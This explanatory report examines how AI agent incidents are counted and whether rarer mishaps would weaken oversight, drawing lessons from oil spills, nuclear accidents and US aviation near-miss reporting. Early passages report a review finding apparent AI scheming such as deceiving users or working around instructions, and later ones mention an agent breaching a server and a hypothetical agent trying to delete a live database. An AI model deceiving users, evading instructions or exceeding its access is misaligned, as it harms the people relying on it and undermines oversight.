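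Kumar and colleagues decline to infer a trend from their figures because the counts depend on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took an action. If a site like that stopped publishing for a year, agents would seem to have become safer. The researchers work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

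One count of users' own posts includes a comparison meant to allow for changes in attention. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a review of more than 180,000 transcripts of AI use, which found 698 cases of apparent scheming, such as deceiving a user or working around instructions. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold. Growing attention alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the increase, but growing use might. Because OraCore's summary is second-hand, its numbers deserve less weight than those from the databases.

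### Why a fall in the count would prove little

If all these counts fell in 2027, the counts alone would not show whether agents were failing less often, users had stopped noticing failures, or newspapers had stopped covering failures because they had become common, as Birkland's hypothesis about frequent events suggests.

Companies could also find more failures before outsiders do. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 records from the AI Incident Database, leaving out scams and other deliberate misuse. Companies' internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had revealed the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues think the database probably misses many failures that companies find and fix before the public hears of them. Better internal monitoring could therefore lower the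 public count even if agents made just as many mistakes, though it might also reduce the harm.

Sometimes people disagree about whether AI caused a failure. Amazon held a meeting in March 2026 after a series of outages. An internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to other outlets' reports cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. Outsiders have little evidence for judging such disputes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public reports leave out records an investigator would want, such as an agent's written reasoning or its browser history.

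Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. If the same fault deletes files for a thousand people, a database could show one record or a thousand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. Kumar and colleagues give a coordinated campaign or advisory one record however many people it affects, so a fault could spread to many more users without adding to the count.

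Even the databases' coverage of the same period differs. When Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two public collections, they found 20 in one and 16 in the other, with only six in both. They then built their own set of 695 incidents from the two collections. To see what their search had missed, they checked a random tenth of the remaining records and found that 8% belonged in the set. At that rate, the 2,775 remaining records would contain roughly 230 missed incidents, easily enough to hide a moderate rise or fall.

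Driverless cars are one of the few cases where news-based counts can be checked against official ones, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the news-based AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for reporting delays barely raised it.

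The comparison makes the database look somewhat worse than it is, because the database also covers cars outside California and Teslas with a human driver supervising. But it is unlikely to capture agents' mistakes any better, because a car crash happens in public, often with witnesses, while an agent's mistake may be visible to only one person.

### Treating incident types like diseases

Public-health agencies face similar problems, since many sick people never see a doctor and the number of tests changes from month to month. Abraham and colleagues propose to borrow the agencies' approach. Instead of reading a raw count as a measure of danger, experts would decide which of six phases a type of incident had reached:

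1. No evidence that it has occurred.
2. Rare occurrence.
3. Rapid expansion, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a persistently high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but less often and with less harm.
6. Rare and mitigated.

To place a type of incident in a phase, analysts correct the count for late reports, then divide it by a measure of use, such as miles driven, and adjust for swings in media attention. Experts who know the technology interpret the result, because Abraham and colleagues found that statistical models alone could not identify the phases reliably. When the researchers classified driverless-car incidents separately using the database and California's records, the two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

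An "endemic" failure is one that is common but no longer news. Suppose that agents made 20 wrong purchases for every million orders, year after year. Newspapers might cover the first few and then lose interest, so anyone who relied on the press would think the problem had gone away. Experts who knew the number of orders could see that the rate had not changed. They could also count wrong purchases separately from unauthorised access to other people's systems, and so would notice if wrong purchases became rare while unauthorised access was spreading.

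Use of agents would have to be measured by something like tasks completed, which the companies that run the agents are best placed to count. Without such figures, researchers use substitutes. In a study of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They concluded that deepfake incidents had been endemic since March 2022. Under their own classification rules, the latest period counted as "mitigated", but they called it "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside measure had reduced the risk at its source. That choice seems reasonable, but it means the classification depends heavily on the experts' judgment.

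A phase announcement could also attract attention by itself. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database declared in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, and attributed the finding to a study. Abraham and colleagues mention this partly as a warning, because an informal post had come to be treated as research. The episode also suggests that a well-phrased indicator can get a slow, familiar problem back into the news without a new disaster.

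### Whether concern depends on mishaps

Most Americans were worried about AI in autumn 2026. In October, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

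Everyday agent mishaps, such as a wrong grocery order, are unlikely to make anyone fear for the survival of humanity. People also have many other reasons to dislike AI. Of the 148 records that Atherton reviewed for May to July, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, 25 political influence and 12 sexual images or abuse, while the group that included agents had 11. These numbers give an idea of what someone following the news would have read about, though they don't measure how often each harm occurs. Most of those stories would still appear if everyday agent mishaps stopped.

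However, the polls don't rule out that agents' failures affect support for regulation. They followed a summer of news about breaches during companies' own tests, and nobody knows how people would have answered without that news. A better test would be to ask the same people several times over a year whether an agent had failed them and which rules they supported. If support for incident reporting rose after a bad experience and fell when the agent worked well, everyday mishaps would matter even in a country already worried about AI.

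General worry about AI may also do little to build support for particular rules. Someone who fears human extinction may want companies to slow down, yet have no opinion on who should refund a wrong purchase or whether an agent should ask before deleting files. Everyday mishaps give people a direct reason to care about those questions. If mishaps became rare, Americans could keep telling pollsters that AI is moving too fast while hardly anyone pressed for rules on their own agents.

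## Oil spills and nuclear accidents before Congress

AI agents have not been in wide use long enough to show how legislators behave once failures become rare. Congress has dealt with oil spills, nuclear power, earthquakes and hurricanes for much longer, and researchers can use its hearing records to compare how disasters in each field affected the debate.

### Harm that people can see

Birkland made this comparison in a 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*. He noted whether testimony at congressional hearings in the four fields concerned a particular event. He also scored its tone from -1, the most critical, to +1, the most favourable.

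Thirty-nine percent of the testimony on oil spills concerned a particular event, compared with 17% of the testimony on nuclear power. Oil testimony was also far more critical when the witness named a spill, with an average tone of -0.46, compared with -0.06 when the witness did not. The tone of nuclear testimony was much the same whether or not the witness named an accident.

If witnesses were scored only as critical (-1), neutral (0) or favourable (+1), an average of -0.06 could mean that 30% were critical and 24% favourable, close to an even split. An average of -0.46 could mean that 60% were critical and 14% favourable.

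Birkland's explanation is that people can see the harm from an oil spill. Anyone can understand a photograph of a seabird covered in oil, and an oil company can hardly dispute the harm it shows. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979 produced no such photograph. The accident released some radiation, but people disputed whether it had harmed anyone. Opponents of nuclear power could cite the accident as proof of the danger, while supporters could reply that the plant had contained the worst of it.

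Visibility may not explain the whole difference. Nuclear power was controversial before 1979, so many witnesses probably had fixed positions. The tone of testimony is also a narrow measure of an accident's effects. Three Mile Island barely altered the tone of hearings, but within a year American nuclear companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants.

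The history of tanker spills supports Birkland's explanation, because the amount of oil spilled is a poor guide to which spills became famous. The Exxon Valdez spilled 37,000 tonnes when it ran aground in Alaska in 1989. ITOPF, an organisation that sends staff to tanker spills around the world, ranks that spill only 36th by size in its *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*. In 1991 the ABT Summer lost seven times as much oil 700 nautical miles off Angola, and few people have heard of it. ITOPF notes that several of the largest spills needed little or no clean-up because the oil never reached a coast.

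Most spills get little attention wherever they happen. Hoffbauer and Ramos (2014) report that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) responded to 178 oil spills in 2009. It responded to only 60 spills and other incidents in 2010, the year of the Gulf of Mexico disaster.

Birkland's averages also suggest that oil hearings would become less critical if spills became rarer. With 39% of the testimony about a particular spill, the average tone of all oil testimony would be about -0.22. If that share fell to 10% and nothing else changed, the average would be -0.10, less than half as critical, even though no witness had changed their mind about oil companies. For nuclear power, fewer accidents would make almost no difference, since accidents had so little effect on the tone of testimony.

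This calculation attributes the criticism to the named spill, which is only partly right. Committees choose their witnesses, and after a spill they are likely to invite people it harmed, such as the owners of ruined fishing businesses. But events also influence Congress this way, because without the spill those witnesses would have no losses to describe.

### Experts with proposals ready

Birkland also found a contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes. Seismologists, engineers and other specialists formed an organised community that wanted governments to reduce the damage from future earthquakes. When an earthquake struck, these specialists had research and proposals ready, and they helped turn the attention it drew into prevention policy. In 1977 Congress set up a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards. No comparable community pressed for measures to prevent hurricane damage,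 and Congress responded to hurricanes mostly with relief for the victims.

Damaging hurricanes hit the United States more often than damaging earthquakes do, but the earthquake field did better at prevention because people in it had prepared. Frequent, visible disasters were therefore not enough to produce prevention. This is one of the better reasons to doubt that rarer agent mishaps must mean weaker rules.

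Relief also seems to win more votes than prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimate that raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no significant effect on the vote. Government spending was in line with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

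Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on disaster preparedness over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that reduction was worth about $49 million, while the extra preparedness cost $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7 in a single cycle. Some measures, such as flood barriers, keep working for years. After allowing for wear and for the lower value of future savings, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 for every dollar spent.

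These figures are uncertain, since the standard error of the estimate implies that a dollar could have saved anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in one cycle. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, so if officials picked the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would save less. Even so, the low end of the range is more than the money spent.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Relief that paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris, had no significant effect on the vote, and neither did prevention. Voters may therefore have rewarded relief more because they like receiving money than because they dislike prevention.

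The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* defends voters more strongly. It summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. The two findings are compatible, since people may favour preparedness when a researcher asks and still not reward it in an election, because they don't know what their government has spent or what damage the spending prevented.

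Politicians could face the same incentives with AI agents. Constituents are grateful to a legislator who helps them recover money after an agent makes a wrong purchase. Voting for an incident-reporting rule may prevent a thousand such purchases, but the people it protected would not know. The comparison with flood barriers probably overstates the difficulty of passing a reporting rule, because companies would bear most of the cost of reporting, while flood barriers compete with other federal spending.

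### How the Exxon Valdez ended a deadlock

Congress had been trying to pass a comprehensive law on oil spills long before the Exxon Valdez, so in Kingdon's terms the policy stream had been ready for years. The House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee held its first hearings in 1975 and approved a bill in that Congress and in each one that followed, but none became law. According to NOAA, Representative Walter Jones introduced the bill that finally succeeded on March 16, 1989. Eight days later the Exxon Valdez spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound.

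Congress took almost 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill to enact the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, even though the disaster was on television and a bill was already written. The Senate passed its version in August 1989 and the House followed in November, but negotiations to reconcile the two stalled. In June 1990, Crow suggested in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that recent tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push Congress to act. Both chambers passed the final bill unanimously that August. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous votes to public concern about the Exxon Valdez and about three other offshore spills that occurred within 24 hours.

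The Exxon Valdez spill got the bill through each chamber, but legislators may have needed the later spills to agree on a final version. If tankers had been safer in 1990, the Exxon Valdez would have stood out even more, yet the bill might still have stalled. Nobody can be sure, since both chambers had already voted for a law and might have settled their differences anyway. But the episode fits Kingdon's observation that people find it harder to dismiss several accidents close together.

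Other disasters have led to laws. An article also called *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* lists the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, which led to the Superfund law on contaminated sites, and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people and led to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The second law makes companies report the hazardous chemicals they hold, so a single catastrophe, even one abroad, can lead to mandatory disclosure.

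### Fewer spills, then Deepwater Horizon

Tanker spills became much rarer in the following decades. ITOPF counts spills of 7 tonnes or more worldwide:

| Period | Spills | Oil lost (tonnes) | Share lost in the ten largest spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 358 | 1,134,000 | 73% |
| 2000s | 181 | 196,000 | 75% |
| 2010s | 63 | 164,000 | 91% |
| 2020–2025 | 43 | 42,000 | 85% |

There were six such spills in 2025, and the annual number has fallen by more than 90% since the 1970s even though ships now carry more oil. The American law of 1990 can't explain the whole decline, because the figures are worldwide and the decline began earlier. More than half of the large spills (above 700 tonnes) since 1970 happened in the 1970s.

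This decline is easier to trust than a fall in reported agent mishaps would be. ITOPF says reporting of small spills has improved in recent decades, which would raise the count. A tanker spill is also harder to overlook than an agent mishap such as a deleted folder.

Small and large tanker spills seem to have declined together. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the number of spills fell by 82%, from 358 to 63, and the amount of oil lost fell by 86%. The ten largest spills accounted for a growing share of the oil, partly because ten spills were a much larger fraction of the total. Tankers are therefore an example of the benign case, in which fewer accidents mean less danger.

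The next American oil disaster came from a drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, which exploded on April 20, 2010, while drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped from the well. Tanker statistics could not have shown this risk because they exclude offshore platforms, as Our World in Data's *Track oil spills from tankers since the 1970s* (2026) notes. Tankers had become safer while companies were starting to drill in much deeper water, where wells are harder to control.

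### Whether the quiet years weakened oversight

President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill partly blamed the disaster on the quiet years before it. It concluded in January 2011 that Congress appeared to have developed "a false sense of security" about offshore drilling since the Exxon Valdez spill. Members of Congress had supported drilling but had not introduced any legislation on the risks of drilling in deep water. The commission found similar complacency among the companies and attributed it to the absence of major crises and the large profits available.

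The commission also described rules and equipment that had not kept up with the danger. The 1990 law still limited a company's liability for damages from an offshore spill to $75 million, unless the company was grossly negligent, broke a federal safety rule or failed to cooperate. BP waived the limit and set aside $20 billion for claims, but a smaller company might have gone bankrupt. Clean-up crews relied on floating barriers, chemical dispersants and skimmers, as crews had in Alaska 21 years earlier.

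Randall Luthi, who directed the agency that regulated offshore drilling from 2007 to early 2009, rejected the charge of complacency. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel*, he pointed out that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf, 14,000 of them in deep water, without a similar accident, and said that this was not luck. The record is good evidence that blowouts on that scale were rare, but weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. If every deep-water well had a 1 in 14,000 chance of such a blowout, companies would still have a 37% chance of drilling 14,000 wells without one. A regulator could not use that record to distinguish a safe industry from one that should expect a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars about once in every 14,000 wells.

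Weaver, in an article on offshore regulation, cites figures showing that deaths per hour worked in offshore oil and gas were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones between 2004 and 2009. Officials looking for a warning before 2010 could have found one, but they seem to have focused on a single indicator, the lack of major spills, as Jones and Baumgartner would expect.

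The weak oversight seems to be older than the decline in spills, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the decline caused it. Weaver quotes Mary Kendall, then acting inspector general of the Interior Department, who said that the disaster challenged 40 years of belief in the safety of offshore drilling under existing rules. That belief would date from about 1970, when tanker spills were most frequent. The Exxon Valdez had not shaken it, perhaps because a tanker running aground is little evidence about the safety of a well. More frequent tanker spills also would not have changed how Congress organized its oversight. The commission found that no congressional committee had the job of overseeing drilling safety separately from the goal of producing more oil and collecting royalties.

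The quiet years probably made it easier for Congress to neglect drilling, but they were one cause among several. The evidence also suggests that oversight failed to keep up with a growing risk, not that Congress removed safeguards because spills had become rare. Protection against AI agent failures could weaken in the same way if companies gave agents more access and harder tasks while the rules stayed the same.

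After the explosion, the executive branch moved much faster than Congress had in 1989. The Interior Department abolished the drilling regulator on June 18, 2010, less than two months later, and transferred its work to a new bureau, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. But a fast response does not guarantee safety, and Carrigan warns in *Reform in Real Time* that symbolic responses to a disaster can leave people believing the underlying problem is fixed. Congress was slower to act. Mulkern, a reporter for the news service Greenwire, wrote in 2010 that it was struggling to agree on a response and that the politics were harder than after the Exxon Valdez.

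The commission wanted Congress to oversee drilling even when there had been no recent disaster, so it recommended that the responsible committees hold a hearing every year on drilling technology, safety and environmental protection. An annual hearing on AI agents would cost little and could go ahead even in a year without a notable mishap. After such a year, though, the committees would mostly be discussing information from the companies.

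### Agent failures that leave nothing to photograph

Most agent failures are more like Three Mile Island than an oil spill. When an agent breaks into a server, the evidence is a set of log entries that few people can read. The company can say that its staff noticed in time or that the agent took nothing of value, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise. Politicians can still react to such events, as the 2026 letters about OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face showed. But the nuclear hearings suggest that witnesses would then argue over what the event meant, and each side would find support for what it already believed.

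Some everyday mishaps are much easier to understand than others. Anyone can imagine losing 15 years of family photographs, and nobody disputes that it is a loss. Among agent failures, these cases are the closest equivalent to an oiled seabird, though they have less effect on television. They may also be the first to disappear, because simple safeguards can prevent many of them. The remaining failures would then be the ones that are hardest to picture and easiest to dispute. As a result, political pressure could fall more than the number of mishaps does, even if the average remaining failure did more damage.

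An organised group of specialists could make up for some of this, as seismologists and engineers did for earthquakes. Security researchers and the editors of incident databases already do part of this work for AI. But someone studying a failure inside an AI company usually has to ask the company for the logs, while seismologists can record earthquakes with their own instruments.

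## US airline safety: learning from near misses when crashes are rare

Air travel is the strongest counterexample to the claim that oversight weakens as accidents become rarer. In 1996, two American airliners, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, crashed and killed 340 people. Excluding small commuter planes, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Aviation workers still reported mistakes and hazards in growing numbers during those years, because the United States had a system for collecting reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes. But in January 2025 a helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, where pilots and controllers had reported close calls for years.

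### A reporting system that began with a crash

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. According to NASA (2013), a United Airlines crew had earlier misunderstood a clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, but there was no channel for warning other airlines.

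NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the idea of such a channel to the 1958 hearings on the law that created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. The FAA started a reporting programme only in May 1975, five months after the crash, which came 16 years after the hearings. United's near miss had not been enough on its own to prompt the programme. In April 1976 NASA began to receive the reports instead, since crews were unlikely to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

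### How a report becomes an alert

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. NASA handles them in these steps:

1. The reporter describes the event online or on a paper form, with their name and contact details on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff includes experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
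3. If the report describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, the analysts can send an alert, without names, to an organisation with the authority to fix it.
4. The analysts combine reports of the same event, choose some for closer study and may phone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of the report, removes identifying details from its files and destroys the original.
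6. Reports that analysts have studied closely go into a database that anyone can search.

The strip is valuable because the FAA offers limited immunity to people who report. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they can prove they reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found another by the same person in the previous five years. A separate regulation, quoted in NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using the reports themselves to punish people. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. Anyone designing a safe harbour for AI developers would also have to decide which failures are too serious for immunity.

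People also report for reasons other than immunity. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says about 42% of reports have nothing to do with infractions.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many of the resulting fixes are small. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport responded to an alert by agreeing to repaint and enlarge an X on pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway. NASA cannot order anyone to correct a problem, so the system probably works best when the fix is cheap and nobody objects to it.

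ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, although fatal crashes had become much rarer. This suggests that people don't necessarily become less willing to disclose failures as failures become rarer, at least when the law protects those who report. Part of the growth must come from heavier air traffic and easier online reporting. The number of reports also fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistical claims based only on the number of reports.

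### The Colgan crash and the years after it

The last major crash before the long gap was Colgan Air Flight 3407, which stalled and fell on a house near Buffalo, New York, on February 12, 2009, killing all 49 people on board and one person in the house. The captain had reacted to the stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Relatives of the victims lobbied Congress, and a new aviation safety law took effect in August 2010, less than 18 months after the crash.

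The best-known rule that followed requires most new airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have disqualified either of them. The law also led to stricter limits on pilots' working hours. A crash had again led to better ways of learning without crashes, because the law made airlines adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding hazards before they cause an accident.

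The following years were very safe. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, give the risk of US commercial flying as 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. If American airlines carry roughly 800 million passengers a year, that is one death about every 40 years. The Potomac collision killed 64 people on the airliner. Spread over the 16 years since Colgan, those deaths alone come to about 0.5 per 100 million passengers, more than 150 times the earlier figure. As with the 14,000 deep-water wells before Deepwater Horizon, a long period without a disaster was weak evidence about the risk of one.

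### Which near misses airlines learn from

Madsen and colleagues studied whether airlines could keep improving once they had few accidents to learn from. They found that airlines became safer after their own accidents and those at other airlines, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Airlines made changes after near misses only when there were obvious signs of a major risk.

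Madsen told the newspaper that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world. He worried about the near misses that seemed benign, because airlines concentrated on risks that had already caused accidents and could overlook those that had not yet done so.

Because a near miss ends well, the people involved can easily mistake it for proof that their safeguards work. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a company's live database and a confirmation step stops it. The company could take this as evidence that the safeguard is reliable, or as a warning that the agent tries to delete databases. If such attempts became common and the safeguard always held, staff could easily come to treat them as routine.

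### What the records contained before the Potomac collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac that crossed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach.

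The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. For NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its investigators searched the records of earlier close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport:

| Record | Period | Close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports through airline programmes | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 |
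| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 – August 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 |
| NASA's public ASRS database | 1988 – 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 – February 2025 | 0 |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 85 |

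The same event may appear in several rows, and the two figures of 85 are a coincidence. The most widely quoted number, 15,214, makes the danger seem more obvious than it was. That is 13 encounters a day, or 1.6% of all commercial take-offs and landings, and many were probably ordinary passes in which the helicopter crew could see the plane and keep clear of it. The 85 closest encounters are more alarming, because they happened about once every two weeks.

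Some reports described the problem precisely. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, an airline pilot told ASRS that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below while the plane was coming in to land. Air traffic control had given no warning. The pilot suggested better separation between planes on that approach and helicopters flying along the river.

However, Reagan National looked safer than average on one common indicator. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. From 2020 to early 2025, pilots near the airport received 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the system does not give these instructions to a plane descending below 900 feet, because there would be too many false alarms. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Analysts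 relying on this indicator could not have seen the danger where planes crossed Route 4. Jones and Baumgartner's warning about relying on one indicator therefore applies even to a regulator with excellent data.

### Why the data did not lead to action

Controllers at the airport had known about the danger for more than a decade. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a group of them proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Members of the group told the NTSB that they never received a formal answer, though one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no written record of the proposal or any reply.

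The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the site of the 2025 collision. The FAA's chart office refused because, under its definitions, hotspots are places on the ground.

An automated FAA system also flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, according to NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). They focused more on whether anyone had broken a rule than on how close the aircraft had come. Radar data from another FAA system contained 348 encounters within 500 feet between 2018 and early 2025, but the FAA had not used that system to look for them.

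The information also did not reach everyone who could have used it. The Army did not take part in the main programme for sharing safety data and did not routinely monitor its helicopters' flights. Most helicopter operators did not know how often their aircraft set off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures after finding out, which suggests that telling operators about their own near misses can be enough to make them act.

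Repetition also made close calls seem normal. In the 30 minutes before the collision, the tower's conflict alarm could be heard during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alarms are false or unhelpful. Helicopter crews routinely told controllers that they could see a plane and would stay clear of it, sometimes before they had seen it, and the practice had worked so often that people stopped questioning it.

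Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. At its public meeting in January 2026, the NTSB heard that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad," the Washington Examiner reported. Controllers at Reagan National, however, said they felt comfortable using the confidential programme and filed about 40 reports a year. Confidentiality protects the person who reports, but not a manager whose unit looks worse when more reports come in. A company that published its AI agents' near misses would also look worse the more it reported.

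### A planned requirement that Congress repealed

The quiet years also affected legislation. Aircraft near busy airports have to broadcast their position using equipment called ADS-B Out, but they do not have to carry ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and shows pilots where other aircraft are. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to start writing a rule that would require ADS-B In at the busiest airports, and the FAA planned to finish it by 2022. Congress repealed the instruction in 2018, before the FAA had issued the rule. In November 2024, twelve weeks before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not pursue further ADS-B requirements for aircraft operators.

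The NTSB simulated what would have happened if the airliner had carried a warning system based on ADS-B In. The crew would have received a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's direction and distance. The actual warning, "Traffic, traffic," came about 20 seconds before the collision.

The repeal of the ADS-B In requirement is a clearer case of weakening than offshore drilling, where Congress neglected to update the rules but did not withdraw any. It happened almost ten years after the Colgan crash, when no recent disaster gave legislators a reason to defend the requirement. But the timing does not prove that rarer crashes caused the repeal. The cost of new equipment may have been reason enough, and the FAA had argued since 2007, before the Colgan crash, that ADS-B In was unnecessary.

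### What changed after the collision

In March 2025 the NTSB issued urgent recommendations before finishing its investigation. NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) called the distance between helicopter Route 4 and planes landing on runway 33 an "intolerable risk". The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts on March 14, 44 days after the collision. The controllers had first asked for the change almost twelve years earlier.

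According to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, the agency also stopped letting helicopters and planes near Reagan National rely on seeing each other to stay apart, and began reviewing other airports with similar traffic. In January 2026 the NTSB made 50 recommendations, including that the FAA define close encounters by objective criteria and publish a database of them, so that outsiders could see where they were becoming more common.

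Congress was slower. The Senate passed its bill, the ROTOR Act, unanimously in December 2025, and the House passed a broader one, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. Negotiations dragged on, largely over military aircraft, and in July the NTSB was still pressing for a single bill (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). The leaders of the main committees announced a deal on December 7, 2026, more than 22 months after the collision. Its main terms would require aircraft that must broadcast their position to also carry ADS-B In by the end of 2031, bar the military from switching off its broadcasts on routine flights, and require the FAA to review helicopter routes across the country (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*).

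As of that day, neither chamber had voted on the final text, which the committees' leaders expected to add to a large year-end package. If it passes, the deadline for ADS-B In will fall almost seven years after the collision. Congress had not passed a law as quickly as it did after the Colgan crash, even though this disaster happened near the Capitol, a proposal was ready, and the Senate had voted unanimously.

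### Information and political force

The Potomac collision alone is an unfair test of near-miss reporting, because investigators study a reporting system most closely when it has failed. Some of NASA's 7,436 alerts may have prevented crashes, but nobody can count how many. The long period without a major crash is at least consistent with a system that finds many hazards in time. A good collection of near misses could also give regulators of AI agents much of the information they would otherwise get from accidents, provided that the companies or their staff report them.

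Near misses also supplied plenty of information about Reagan National, but few people outside aviation had a reason to demand action. After the collision, the victims' families had one, and many travelled repeatedly to the Capitol to lobby, according to Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). In November 2026 they stood in the shape of an aeroplane around 67 empty chairs outside the Capitol. Tim and Sheri Lilley, whose son Sam was the airliner's first officer, said that the risks and many of the solutions had been known long before. The Colgan families had campaigned in a similar way. The 85 closest encounters recorded by radar left no bereaved families, and many of the passengers probably never learned that a helicopter had been so close.

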